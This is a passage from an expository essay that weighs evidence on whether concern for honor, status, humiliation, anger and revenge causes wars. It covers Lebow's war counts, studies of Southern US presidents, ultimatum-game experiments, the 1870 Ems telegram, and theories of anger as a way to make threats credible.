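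The categories and the judgments are also largely Lebow's own. He reports no independent second coder for the motives, and for several important wars he relied on case studies he had written earlier to support the same theory. Some of his counts are inconsistent. In the article, he attributes 29 initiations to rising powers in one place and 16 wars in another, and gives the total number of initiators as both 107 and 120.

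Random coding mistakes probably would not change the ranking, because security would overtake standing only if 22 of the 62 wars coded as standing, more than a third, should have been coded as security. But a consistent tendency to code wars as standing when another historian would code them as security could change the ranking, and only independent coders could rule that out.

Moody also objects that Lebow ran no tests of statistical significance. Lebow had already argued that there is nothing to test because he included every relevant war rather than a sample. He is right if the aim is only to describe those 94 wars. But explaining why wars happen requires comparing them with disputes that ended peacefully, which a significance test on the wars alone would not do. If standing was at stake in 66 percent of wars and also in 66 percent of the disputes that states settled, states would often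 quarrel over it, but it would not make a quarrel more likely to end in war.

Fearon's argument doesn't depend on what states are competing for. Two states could compete for status and still find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, so knowing that a government wanted status doesn't explain why bargaining failed. This matters for Lebow's claim that his data give no support to rationalist theories. His count also covers only the motives of states that started wars, and he acknowledges that security was a primary concern for the states they attacked.

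His second argument against rationalist theories is that initiators choose badly. They won 46 wars, lost 45 and drew 6, and he thinks rational leaders should do better. But a rational state can start a war it expects to lose. In the ten-year example, B attacks with a 40 percent chance of victory because its prospects will be much worse next year. Initiators also lost eight of the nine wars that drew in most of the great powers. But a war is more likely to become that large when other powers join in against the initiator, so these nine are partly selected for having gone badly for the initiator.

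Better evidence for Lebow's view comes from cases in which leaders had good information and ignored it. He argues that people must take risks to win honor, so those who seek it tend to dismiss warnings, especially if they are also angry. If so, honor distorts leaders' beliefs as well as how they value outcomes. Prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people gamble mainly to avoid losses. Lebow expects leaders to gamble for gains as well when honor is at stake, a prediction the political scientist Richard Mansbach highlighted in a 2012 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Lebow's earlier work.

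In his newer study, *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of 88 wars and armed interventions since 1945, and says that the necessary information was often available. He takes these cases to be close to all the significant uses of force between states in that period. He sorts them into fifteen types, including border disputes, revenge and leaders' attempts to gain recognition, and codes the immediate goal and the underlying motive (fear, interest or honor). Very few had identifiable economic motives. He also argues that the great powers have been among the last to learn that war no longer brings status.

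The new study avoids some problems of the old one, because records since 1945 are fuller and the list includes smaller conflicts. It still has no peaceful disputes for comparison, and Lebow again runs no significance tests. Hindsight can also bias the judgment that a leader miscalculated. When a leader can't know how much a war would hurt an opponent, even a sensible gamble looks like a miscalculation once it fails.

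### Presidents raised in the South

A more direct test would compare leaders who care a great deal about honor with similar leaders who care less. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016) makes a rough version of this comparison among US presidents. About a third of them grew up in the South, which researchers have long studied as a culture of honor, where people care greatly about a man's reputation for standing up to threats and insults. Nobody decides where a future president grows up in order to affect foreign policy, so Dafoe and Caughey treat presidents' origins as a haphazard source of variation in how much they care about their reputation for resolve.

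Dafoe and colleagues first built a formal model, which predicts that leaders who care more about their reputation for resolve will use force more often in disputes, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more of them. The prediction about winning is useful because it helps distinguish these leaders from reckless ones, who would have no obvious reason to win more often. Presidents who hate to back down would win more because some opponents will give up first.

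Dafoe and Caughey then compared disputes under Southern and non-Southern presidents, using statistical matching to make the comparison fairer. They used permutation inference to test whether chance could explain the differences, reshuffling the labels many times and counting how often this produced gaps as large as the real ones. They also tested the predictions jointly, which is a stricter test than finding one result that fits. They report that disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

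These effects are large, but they rest on few presidents. Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* points out that only 11 Southerners have held the office. Hundreds of disputes would not solve this problem, because disputes under the same president share his personality, advisers and times. One or two unusual Southern presidents could account for much of the difference. Dafoe and Caughey illustrate their theory by comparing Johnson with Kennedy, but Johnson inherited a worsening situation in Vietnam that might have led a Northerner to escalate too.

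The comparison could also be confounded. Southern presidents may differ from others in party, military experience, or when they served, and voters may choose a Southerner when they want a tougher foreign policy. Dafoe and Caughey considered other characteristics of Southern presidencies and concluded that these don't seem to explain the whole pattern. That makes a simple alternative explanation less likely, but with 11 presidents they can't adjust for many differences at once. The Chicago Policy Review article describes the results as evidence of different attitudes to risk, which a Southern upbringing could affect without making presidents care more about honor.

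Even so, this study supports the claim that concern for resolve *causes* states to fight better than Lebow's count does, because it compares leaders and makes several predictions that could have failed. It does not show whether Southern presidents valued resolve as a means or an end. A childhood in a culture of honor could teach someone that backing down is shameful, that it invites further attacks, or both.

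### Status deficits and humiliated states

Lebow's theory implies that almost every state wants status, so it does not easily explain why only some fight for it. Jonathan Renshon argues that states become dangerous when they have less status than they think they deserve. Dafoe and colleagues describe an early form of his theory, in which a state looks at how much status its peers get for a given amount of power. If its peers are half as powerful but just as highly ranked, it will feel cheated. China, for example, is more likely to compare itself with Russia and the United States than with Belize.

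In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Renshon tests this theory by measuring a state's status from the diplomats it receives, giving more weight to those sent by important states. He finds that states with larger status deficits are more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. He also finds that starting and winning conflicts tends to raise a state's status over the following years. If so, fighting for status may be rational, even for a government that wants status only for the influence it brings.

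The main difficulty is that a status deficit often accompanies other causes of war. Recognition tends to lag behind power, so a state that has grown quickly will usually have a deficit. It will also have more military options and more frightened neighbors, and bargaining theory predicts that shifting power raises the risk of war whether or not anyone feels slighted. Causation could also run the other way, because governments may withdraw diplomats from a state they already expect to fight. The link between deficits and conflict is therefore more convincing than the claim that dissatisfaction explains all of it.

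Humiliation is a more sudden version of the same problem. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), Joslyn Barnhart found that great powers become more likely after a humiliating defeat or loss to attack states that had nothing to do with it. France, for example, lost Alsace and Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and seized Tunisia ten years later.

This finding helps separate humiliation from revenge, which belongs with anger. Tunisia had not harmed France, so taking it could not be revenge. But it could show other governments, and the French themselves, that France was still a great power. Barnhart's result also suggests that much of the risk from humiliated states falls on weaker bystanders. If these states mainly wanted revenge, their conquerors would bear most of the risk.

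A defeated state may also have practical reasons for conquest. It may attack a weak target because it can't yet beat the victor, or take new territory to replace what it lost. Bismarck had encouraged France to take Tunisia, hoping to distract the French from Alsace and Lorraine. A status motive would be more convincing if humiliated states chose conspicuous but unprofitable conquests more often than equally weakened states whose losses had not been humiliating.

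### When leaders talk about honor

A rationalist can accept that leaders constantly talk about honor and still deny that honor causes wars. Leaders may use the word to rally the public or to convince an opponent that they won't back down. Suppose B's leader announces that the nation's honor is at stake, so that the government will now lose support worth 10 to it if it makes any concession. The least that B will accept rises from 30 to 40. If A understands this, B gets a better deal, even if its leader doesn't care about honor.

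This tactic affects the bargain just as a real fear of humiliation worth 10 would, so quotations from speeches are weak evidence that a leader really values honor. A leader who uses honor only as a tactic would not knowingly rule out every deal both sides could accept. If both leaders make speeches that raise their penalty for conceding by 11, no such deal remains, and both have miscalculated. When honor is only a tactic, then, talk of it leads to war through misjudgment or hidden information. But a leader who really values honor enough might refuse every available deal even with complete information.

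Dafoe and colleagues doubt that it is productive to set rational accounts against psychological ones, because neither side has specified its theory precisely enough to make different predictions. For instance, critics of rational accounts call it irrational to interpret new evidence in light of old beliefs, but an ideal reasoner does that too. This is a good reason to distrust broad claims that either side has won. Narrower tests are still possible, since actors who want honor for its own sake should, in some situations, behave differently from those who use it as a tool.

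One such situation is a secret concession. If leaders care about reputation or status, secrecy should make it easier for them to give way, but it shouldn't help much if they would despise themselves for yielding. Kennedy insisted on keeping the Turkish missile deal secret, which suggests that he cared what others would think. It doesn't show whether he wanted their good opinion for its own sake or for its effect on the next crisis.

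Private records help for a similar reason. A leader who speaks of honor in public but with close advisers discusses only likely losses and the chances of winning is probably using talk of honor as a tool. If the leader also invokes honor in a diary or a closed meeting, the motive is more likely to be real, although leaders also use such meetings to persuade colleagues and impress posterity.

Offers of compensation could test more sharply whether a state wants reputation as a means or honor as an end. In the example with two opportunistic neighbors, B refuses to concede because it expects to lose 24 later if it does. If B wants reputation only as a means, it should accept an outside power's offer of 24 in money or a guarantee against those neighbors. If B cares about honor as an end, the guarantee would not remove its objection, and it might treat the money as a second insult. An apology should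 do little for a B that fears its neighbors but a great deal for one that feels dishonored. Real crises seldom allow such clean comparisons, because governments usually offer money, guarantees and gestures together. Experiments could vary them separately, though the participants would not be the leaders who decide on war.

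## Anger and the wish for revenge

Anger is directed at someone in particular. France could ease its humiliation after 1871 by taking Tunisia, but that did not punish Germany. Revenge means harming someone in return for a past harm, as an end in itself. It is the clearest case of the exception Fearon set aside, because a vengeful state gets satisfaction from the fighting itself, written as *r* in the earlier arithmetic. Whether revenge causes wars depends on how large *r* is and on whether the people who want revenge influence the decision to fight.

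### From harm to punishment

Suppose a shell from A's side of the border kills a farmer in B. If people in B think A's gunners misread a map, they may grieve and demand more care, but they have little reason to be angry. If they think the gunners aimed at the farm, and that the farmer had done nothing to deserve it, they will probably want somebody to suffer. They may blame the gunners, the general who gave the order, A's government or everyone in A, and the more people they blame, the more targets will satisfy them.

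According to Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, angry people often begin by confronting the offender and questioning his motives. They become more aggressive if he is not conciliatory, but an apology calms them when it signals that his intentions or behavior have changed. Anger also fades with time, faster for some people than for others. Liberman and Skitka (2018) found in *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq* that the desire to avenge September 11 lasted longer among Americans who saw Arabs and Muslims as all alike.

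Each of these steps gives A a chance to avoid a war at little loss to itself. If anger has raised the least that B will accept from 30 to 45, A can prove that the shelling was an accident, put the gunners on trial or apologize. Any of these may be easier for A than conceding another 15.

### What anger is for

Evolutionary psychologists have proposed two main functions for anger and the wish for revenge. Both accounts use the welfare tradeoff ratio, which is the weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to their own. If A's ratio toward B is 0.5, A will do something that lowers B's welfare by 10 as long as A gains more than 5. If the ratio is zero, A ignores B's welfare, and if it is negative, A will accept some loss to hurt B.

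Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides developed the recalibration account, in which anger is a way of bargaining for better treatment. B gets angry when A's behavior shows that A gives B's welfare less weight, relative to A's own, than B expected. B then threatens to harm A, or to stop helping, until A gives B's welfare more weight.

This account makes the odd prediction that, for the same harm, people should be less angry at someone who gained more by harming them. Suppose A does something that harms B by 10 units. If A gained 8 from it, A's ratio could be as high as 0.8, but if A gained only 2, the ratio must be below 0.2. The smaller gain therefore shows more contempt for B. If anger were mainly resentment of inequality, B should instead be angrier when A gained more.

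Sell and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey, and among the Shuar people of Ecuador. Righi and Silva Júnior repeated the study with 225 Brazilians, who read about conflicts that varied in what the victim lost, what the offender gained, and whether the offender had singled out the victim. Their findings largely confirmed the earlier results, with moderate to large effects. Antisocial personality traits made little difference, except that narcissism predicted stronger anger when the offender had singled out the victim. The participants were reading stories rather than experiencing real conflicts, and a third of them had completed postgraduate studies, but the agreement across such different populations is still impressive.

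If anger is a bargaining tool, it should also be more useful to people who can do damage. A weak person who gets angry may change nothing, or may provoke an attack. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* cites studies of Western and non-Western samples that link anger to upper-body strength.

In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that the desire for revenge evolved as a deterrent, because it made aggressors and onlookers expect to gain less from harming the avenger. The aggressor doesn't have to care more about the victim. He may be more careful only when the victim could find out, just as people are polite to a feared coworker but run him down in private. But revenge also destroys whatever the two might have gained from each other later. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which weighs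 the risk of being exploited again against the value of the relationship.

Someone can want revenge purely as an end, without thinking about deterrence, even if the desire became common because of its effects. Similarly, people eat because they are hungry, though hunger evolved because it kept their ancestors alive.

The two accounts overlap so much that few observations favor one over the other. McCullough and colleagues acknowledge their debt to Sell's theory and also describe revenge as raising the offender's ratio. The accounts differ most clearly when others are watching. Suppose A sincerely apologizes for the shelling while two of B's other neighbors look on. B's anger has then served its purpose on the recalibration account, but on the deterrence account B may still have a reason to hit back, because the neighbors might conclude that anyone can shell B and escape retaliation by apologizing.

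Neither account is evidence that revenge between states works. McCullough and colleagues model individuals and take no position on groups. In a small band, the person who takes revenge runs the risk and gains the safety that follows. A voter who demands revenge on another country has only a tiny share of either, so the desire for revenge could persist in politics even where it only harms the country.

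### Paying to punish in the ultimatum game

The best laboratory evidence that people will give up something to punish others comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) reviews experiments in which proposers offer more than 30 percent of the sum on average and responders often reject offers below 20 percent.

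But a person might reject a low offer because they dislike unequal divisions, not because they are angry. To separate these motives, the psychologist Sally Blount told some responders that the other player had chosen the offer and told others that it was random. People accepted considerably lower offers when they were told the offer was random. Someone who cares only about how the money is divided should treat the same offer the same way in both cases, so at least part of the rejection depends on having somebody to blame.

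Sanfey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in a brain scanner. Each responder saw ten offers that supposedly came from ten different people, and then saw the same offers from a computer. Five of the ten offers split $10 evenly and five were unfair. Responders were again more willing to take a low offer from a computer. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region researchers associate with pain, and the level of activity predicted who would reject. This doesn't show that the emotion was anger, since the insula also responds to disgusting smells and to prices people would rather not pay.

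Andrade and Ariely ran a stronger test, varying people's anger while holding the offer fixed. They made some people angry and others happy for reasons unrelated to the game, then offered each person $4 out of $20. The angry group rejected the offer more often. A taste for fairness can't explain this difference, because everyone faced the same division. But the study had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from anger making people harsher and how much from happiness making them more forgiving.

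These experiments are often used to explain wars, but punishment in them costs the punisher much less than it costs the other player. Someone who refuses an offer of $4 out of $20 gives up $4 to take $16 from the other player, which shows only that they value each dollar of the other player's loss at 25 cents or more. In the one-shot example, if B fights instead of accepting a 60–40 split, each side loses 10. At 25 cents on the dollar, A's loss would be worth only 2.5 to B, so B would settle. B would prefer war to that split only if it valued A's losses at more than four times the minimum implied by the refusal.

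### Anger that depends on expectations

How angry people get depends on what they expected. An insult from a friend can hurt more than the same insult from an enemy. Game theorists have built this into a model of two groups that deal with each other indefinitely. Hostile groups always attack, while friendly ones prefer to cooperate if the other group does. Because of accidents, a peaceful act sometimes looks like an attack. A group's anger after an apparent attack equals the chance it had previously given to being treated peacefully, multiplied by the chance that the attack was deliberate.

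For example, if B was 90 percent sure of peaceful treatment and thinks the attack was 80 percent likely to be deliberate, its anger is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After years of fighting, B may expect peaceful treatment only 10 percent of the time, so its anger is only 0.1 even if it is certain that every attack is deliberate. In this model, anger therefore can't keep a war going forever, because people stop being outraged by what they have come to expect. If people got equally angry at every attack, strong enough anger on both sides would lead to permanent conflict.

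In the model, a group that is quick to anger retaliates more, but its friendly opponents retaliate less, because its attacks may come from anger and so are weaker evidence that it is hostile. Overall, a friendly group suffers more attacks if it becomes quicker to anger.

These results depend partly on how little the groups know. In the basic model, each generation sees only the other side's last action. When groups have a longer memory, a clean record makes anger worse after a betrayal, even if the victim is sure that the other side is friendly. This happens between allies. In September 2021 France recalled its ambassador from Washington after Australia dropped a large order for French submarines in favor of an American deal, and the French foreign minister spoke of betrayal. Nobody expected a war. The losses from fighting would have been vastly greater than anything France's anger could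 add to *r*.

### Vengeful publics

In Lehmann's model, voters who wanted an enemy punished could push a calm leader into war. Stein (2015), in *War and Revenge*, argues that some democracies are more belligerent than others because their publics are more vengeful, which makes it easier for leaders to win support for a war. She measures vengefulness by how long a country has kept the death penalty. Democracies that kept it longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts.

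The death penalty is a clever measure of a public's desire for revenge because governments don't adopt it with foreign policy in mind, but it is indirect. The United States and India have both kept capital punishment and have large armed forces and long-standing enemies, so a few such countries could produce much of the link between capital punishment and initiating conflicts for other reasons. A public that trusts the state to execute criminals may also trust it to use force abroad, whether or not it wants revenge. And initiating a conflict can mean a threat or a border clash rather than a full war.

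Surveys can measure the desire to punish more directly. Liberman (2006), in *An Eye for an Eye*, proposed that people who believe in retribution should be more willing to support punitive wars, get more satisfaction from them, and see states that do wrong as more threatening. Liberman (2013), in *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, then asked undergraduates how strongly they endorsed retributive punishment. Those who endorsed it more strongly were more supportive of punishing states that had misbehaved and of torturing detainees, even after he adjusted for party, ideology, humanitarian and security values, and beliefs about how effective force is.

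The last adjustment, for confidence that force works, matters most here because people who support punishment only to prevent later attacks should stop supporting it if they doubt that force works. Beliefs about retribution predicted support even among students who were equally confident that force works, so the students seem to have wanted punishment partly for its own sake. But students who favor harsh punishment may differ from other students in ways that the survey did not measure.

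The experiment in *Terrified or Enraged?* (Wayne 2023) avoids this problem by making some participants angry. In March 2021, Wayne surveyed 5,499 American adults. Most read an invented news report, which they believed was real, about a terrorist attack that had killed at least two Americans. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either shoppers or soldiers. Wayne then asked some participants to write about what had angered them about terrorism, and others to write about what had frightened or reassured them.

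Anger was more common than fear. Among people who read about an attack and received no emotional prompt, 62 percent were more angry than afraid and 18 percent were more afraid than angry. Wayne also analyzed 922,217 tweets from the week after each of sixteen real attacks. Angry words significantly outnumbered anxious ones after nine of the attacks, and the reverse was true after four.

The effects on what people wanted to do were weaker. Simply reading about an attack raised support for retaliation only marginally. The anger prompt raised it too, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the prompt had no effect. Wayne estimated the effect of the fear prompt more precisely, so fear raised support for retaliation at least as reliably as anger did. This qualifies the finding from the surveys after September 11 that angry people supported tougher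 policies than frightened people did.

The clear effect of the anger prompt was on the reasons people gave for retaliation. It made them more likely to say that the purpose was to punish the perpetrators, while the fear prompt made them more likely to say that it was to stop the perpetrators from attacking again. Even here, Wayne could not rule out that the two prompts affected the punitive motive equally, perhaps because the anger prompt also frightened people.

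Anger's effect on partisan differences was the clearest sign that it matters for policy. Republicans were readier to retaliate against jihadists, and Democrats against white nationalists. Giving everyone the anger prompt cut this difference by more than half, mainly because it made Democrats more punitive toward jihadists. So the parties seem to have disagreed partly because they were already angry at different groups.

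The situations in all of these studies differ greatly from a decision to fight. People answering a survey will not have to raise an army or explain the casualties, and those who favor "retaliation" may have in mind an air strike or an arrest rather than a war. Leaders hear from generals, diplomats and allies, often for months, while the participants in Wayne's experiment answered within minutes of reading the news. A wish for revenge can lead to fighting most directly in civil wars, where a man who wants to avenge his brother can join an armed group and do it himself. Such recruits can be highly determined and are unlikely to stop fighting before they have had their revenge.

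### Revenge, reputation and rhetoric over Iraq

A government that retaliates while its people are furious may have a motive other than revenge. It may judge that a country that never hits back will be attacked again. Or it may have decided on war for other reasons and be using the public's anger to win support for it.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a useful test because Iraq had not carried out the September 11 attacks. In an online panel survey, Liberman and Skitka found that Americans who were angrier about the attacks were more belligerent toward Iraq. The effect was strongest among those who saw Arabs and Muslims as a single group, and part of it came from worsened feelings about Arabs and Muslims in general. In the shelling example, people who reacted this way would have blamed everyone in A and some of A's neighbors.

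Mistaken beliefs about Iraq do not explain the link between anger and support for the war. In The National Interest's *After 9/11, America was Out Looking for a Fight*, Liberman reports that anger and desires for revenge correlated with support just as strongly among people who doubted that Iraq was involved in September 11 or had helped terrorists. Most of those who saw "no connection at all" still admitted that an invasion would bring some satisfaction.

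This satisfaction is hard to explain as a calculation about reputation. Perhaps some officials thought that crushing Iraq would frighten America's other enemies. That would explain why they thought the invasion useful, but not why someone would find it satisfying as payback for an attack that Iraq had nothing to do with.

The timing also counts against the idea that leaders manufactured the anger. Liberman and Skitka note that Americans became much more belligerent toward Iraq immediately after the attacks, before President George W. Bush accused the country of seeking weapons of mass destruction or having links with al-Qaeda. Still, Americans had disliked Saddam Hussein since the Gulf War, so it did not take much to turn them against him.

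None of this shows that the public's anger caused the invasion. Bush attacked eighteen months later, after a long campaign to persuade the country. In her later book, Stein argues that leaders use carefully crafted rhetoric to activate their citizens' desire for revenge and channel it into support for war, which gives them more freedom to use force. On this view, a leader who wants a war can use the public's anger, and the same anger might not have led to war under a president who did not want one. The rhetoric and revenge explanations are then both partly right, because the speeches would not have worked on a public that had no wish for revenge.

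### The provocation of 1870

The Franco-Prussian War is the classic case of a government provoking another into attacking it. In July 1870 the French learned that Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, had accepted the Spanish throne. They objected strongly, and on July 12 Leopold's father withdrew the candidacy, which was what France had wanted. But the French foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, now also wanted King William of Prussia to write a conciliatory letter to Emperor Napoleon III and to promise that he would never allow the candidacy again.

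The next day, at the spa town of Ems, the French ambassador, Benedetti, presented William with the demand for a promise. William politely refused, and later sent an adjutant to say that he had received confirmation of Leopold's withdrawal and had nothing to add. One of his officials telegraphed an account of this to the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who shortened it and gave it to the press. Bismarck's cuts included the confirmation, so the king seemed to have brusquely refused to see the ambassador again. In his memoirs, Bismarck claimed to have predicted that the published version would act like "a red rag upon the Gallic bull".

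The text reached Paris on July 14. Crowds called for a march on Berlin. The French ministers wavered for much of the day and at one point favored a European congress, but that night they chose war. France declared it on July 19.

Bismarck had a reason to prefer being attacked, because the south German states had agreed to help Prussia in a defensive war. The French hoped that they would stay out. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if B attacks first, because neutral states will then join A, but B does not expect them to and still puts A's chance at 0.6. Being attacked is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A. B thinks that war is worth 30 to itself, so it will let A have at most 70. Even the best settlement is therefore worth no more to A than being attacked, and the slightest anger on B's side leaves no settlement that both would accept. A can then use an insult to provoke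 an attack that its demands could not.

Gramont's demands also fit the recalibration account of anger fairly well. He had already won on the throne, but he still wanted a sign that Prussia would treat France with more respect. A promise from William would hardly have stopped a Prussian king who later changed his mind, so its value lay largely in Prussia's having to give it.

Both rival explanations fit much of what happened in 1870, though. Gramont made his demands before the telegram existed, so the insult can't have caused them. He also had reports from Benedetti that described a refusal but no insult. This suggests that the telegram gave the war party a pretext. Concern for reputation would also explain the demands, since Prussia had become a much more dangerous neighbor by defeating Austria in 1866 and Napoleon III badly needed a public success.

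The ministers' change of course on July 14 is harder to explain without anger, because the balance of power did not shift between the afternoon and the night. But that evening they heard that Bismarck had sent his version to foreign governments, which made backing down more infuriating and also more damaging to France's reputation. The ministers also badly misjudged the war. Anger may have contributed to this, since it tends to make people optimistic, but they had also accepted the war minister's assurances that the army was ready. Anger was probably one of several reasons that a crisis the French government could still have ended became a war.

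Defeat and the loss of Alsace and Lorraine gave the French a grievance as strong as any in Europe, and politicians talked of *revanche* (revenge) for decades. Yet France did not attack Germany in the next forty-three years, and in 1914 Germany declared war on France. Germany was stronger throughout, so France could expect to lose if it fought alone. Revenge does start some wars, and Lebow counted it as a motive in 11 of the 94 wars he studied, but a state that badly wants revenge may wait indefinitely for a good chance to take it.

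## How anger can make a threat believable

A known desire for revenge can prevent a war as well as start one. Several economists trying to solve a puzzle about threats have argued that anger is useful for this reason, even to someone who would lose by acting on it.

### Threats that would not pay to carry out

Imagine an attacker who can seize something worth 10 from a defender, who then loses 10. The defender can retaliate, which costs the defender 4 and the attacker 15. In material payoffs, which leave out emotional satisfaction, there are three possible results:

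| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 10 | −10 |
| Attack with retaliation | −5 | −14 |

A defender who counts only material payoffs will not retaliate after an attack, because retaliating would increase the loss from 10 to 14. The attacker can work this out beforehand, so the defender's threats do not deter the attack.

Now suppose the defender values revenge at 6. Retaliating after an attack brings 6 in satisfaction for a material loss of 4, so the defender is sure to retaliate. An attacker who knows this expects to end up at −5 and does not attack. Any value of revenge above 4 has the same effect. The vengeful defender keeps the 10 that a calm defender would have lost, and never has to retaliate. This advantage is purely material, since the defender gets no revenge to enjoy. It depends on the attacker recognizing the defender's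 disposition, and on no false alarm triggering retaliation.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out this credibility problem in the 1950s. His main solution was for the person making the threat to give up the freedom to back down. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a similar example in *How the Mind Works* (1997). A car is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that they will not pay more than $16,000. Buying the car for $17,000 would now leave them $2,000 worse off than walking away, so the dealer has to accept $16,000 if that still brings a profit. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory test of Schelling's idea in which people could commit themselves before bargaining began. Responders used such commitments to their advantage, though less than the theory predicts.

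Schelling also noticed that an unreasonable person can have this advantage without arranging a bet. If a man at your door threatens to stab himself unless you give him $10, he is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. But Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) point out in *Credible Threats* that Schelling assumed the power to commit rather than deriving it from anger.

### What Hirshleifer and Frank added

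The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that emotion could serve the same purpose as the bet. His paper *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) distinguished "passions", such as anger and gratitude, which respond to what the other side has done, from "affections", such as benevolence and malevolence, which a person feels regardless.

The distinction matters because a threat fails if the target expects punishment whatever it does, as in the earlier island example. Anger deters because it depends on the offense, whereas a defender who hates the attacker enough to strike in any case gives the attacker no reason to hold back.

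Hirshleifer was building on his dispute with another economist, Gary Becker, who had claimed that a selfish child will act for the good of the whole family if a generous parent shares out the money. Hirshleifer argued that this works only if the parent acts last, since otherwise the child can take the money and then misbehave. Similarly, anger can protect a defender only if the defender can still act after the attack. If the first blow destroys the defender's army, the attacker has no reason to fear the survivors' anger.

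Robert Frank, also an economist, asked why people have such emotions. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, credit his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) with combining game theory, biology and psychology. Frank argued that love, sympathy, jealousy and rage evolved to commit people to actions that would otherwise not be in their interest. On this view, someone who flies into a rage over a small theft may end up worse off from that quarrel, but does better over a lifetime because fewer people steal from them.

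Frank also had to explain how others could know about the emotion. A buyer can show the dealer a written bet, but anger is inside a person's head. If people could fake it perfectly, calm people would get the protection without the risk of damaging fights, and soon nobody would believe an angry face. Frank answered that the signs of emotion are hard to fake. Pinker adds that evolution may have tied emotions to bodily reactions that people can't control, such as blushing and trembling, so that observers could trust the signs. He admits that this theory is unproven, and that he does not know why people never evolved better control of their faces.

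Frank's example from war is the Falklands, which Argentina seized in 1982. He calculated that Britain could have given every islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension for what it spent retaking the islands. Pinker takes this as a case of passion, because Britain no longer had an empire to protect by making an example of Argentina. But Britain still held Gibraltar and Hong Kong, which larger neighbors claimed, so a government acting only on calculation might also have fought. And Britain's willingness to fight, whatever its cause, did not deter Argentina, which had expected Britain to give way.

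Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, object to calling emotions commitment devices. They reserve the term for steps people take on purpose to bind themselves, and nobody gets angry on purpose in that sense. This is partly a dispute about words, but they also argue that commitments backed by external penalties are more reliable signals than commitments backed by feelings. A suicide bomber driven by outrage may falter at the last moment, but one who has recorded a farewell video knows that he and his family will become outcasts if he backs out.

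### Experiments with angry threats

Reed and DeScioli describe a test of whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. People played the ultimatum game online for a dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand from the responder and a short video of the responder's face, which was actually that of an actress looking either angry or neutral. When the demand was for 70 percent of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When it was for 50 percent, her expression made no difference. Anger seems to have made a doubtful threat credible, while the threat behind the demand for 50 percent was credible already. If anger simply intimidated people or made them feel guilty, it should have raised offers in both cases.

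Dufwenberg and colleagues propose that making a threat can create the anger needed to carry it out. In one of their games, player 1 can take $7 and leave player 2 with $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, player 2 can accept the $3 or punish player 1 by destroying all the money. In their model, player 2's frustration is the gap between what player 2 expected to get and the most player 2 can still get. The greater the frustration, the more player 2 enjoys each dollar that player 1 loses.

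If player 2 expected $13 and can now get at most $3, their frustration is 10. Punishing costs player 2 $3 and player 1 $17, so player 2 will punish if, at that level of frustration, each dollar player 1 loses is worth more than about 18 cents to player 2. But a player 2 who expected the grab feels no frustration and accepts the $3, however hot-tempered they are. Making a threat can therefore make it credible. If player 2 threatens to punish and thinks player 1 believes it, player 2 starts to expect the $13, and a grab will then make them furious.

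In the experiment, 294 people played ten versions of this game, and in half of the sessions player 2 could send a message. Player 1 shared 58 percent of the time in those sessions and 41 percent in the others. Slightly over half of the messages were threats. In the versions where player 1 made only one decision, player 1 shared after 66 percent of the threats and 46 percent of the other messages. When player 1 grabbed anyway, player 2 punished 43 percent of the time after a threat and 18 percent after another message. Messages raised the two players' combined earnings by $1.05, because player 2 destroyed the money less often when there were fewer grabs to punish.

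These results fit the theory, but player 2 punished about 30 percent of grabs whether or not messages were allowed, so threats may only have revealed who was already willing to punish. But the same player was more likely to punish in rounds when they had made a threat, so the difference was not just between hot-tempered and mild people. Players who could send messages also reported stronger intentions to punish before they knew whether there would be a grab. Still, players may choose to threaten in the rounds when they already mean to punish.

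In the simpler versions without messages, player 2 punished 65 percent of grabs when punishing cost $1, but only 8 percent when it cost $5. This sensitivity to cost is another reason for caution in using such games to explain wars.

In *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, Yoon (2024) labeled threats and expressions of anger in leaders' public speeches from crises between 1946 and 1996, and found that threats worked better when leaders expressed more anger. But leaders may sound angrier when they care more about the dispute, which would also make them more willing to fight. To test the effect of anger itself, Yoon also ran randomized experiments, in which an adversary's anger made people think the adversary was more willing to use force. *Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon, 2025) reports that threats without anger have little credibility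 and can backfire.

Yoon's participants believed angry leaders partly because they thought anger makes a leader less sensitive to the losses from fighting. This differs slightly from a taste for revenge, because a defender who would lose 4 by retaliating, but feels only half of that loss, still has no reason to retaliate if there is nothing to gain. But if retaliating would also improve the defender's reputation by 3, a calm defender would not retaliate, because the loss of 4 is larger, while an angry one would, because the loss feels like only 2. Yoon also found that a leader's anger makes the public in the leader's country more concerned about the country's reputation, which could give even a leader who was only pretending to be angry a reason to carry out the threat.

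### Guilt, gratitude and affection

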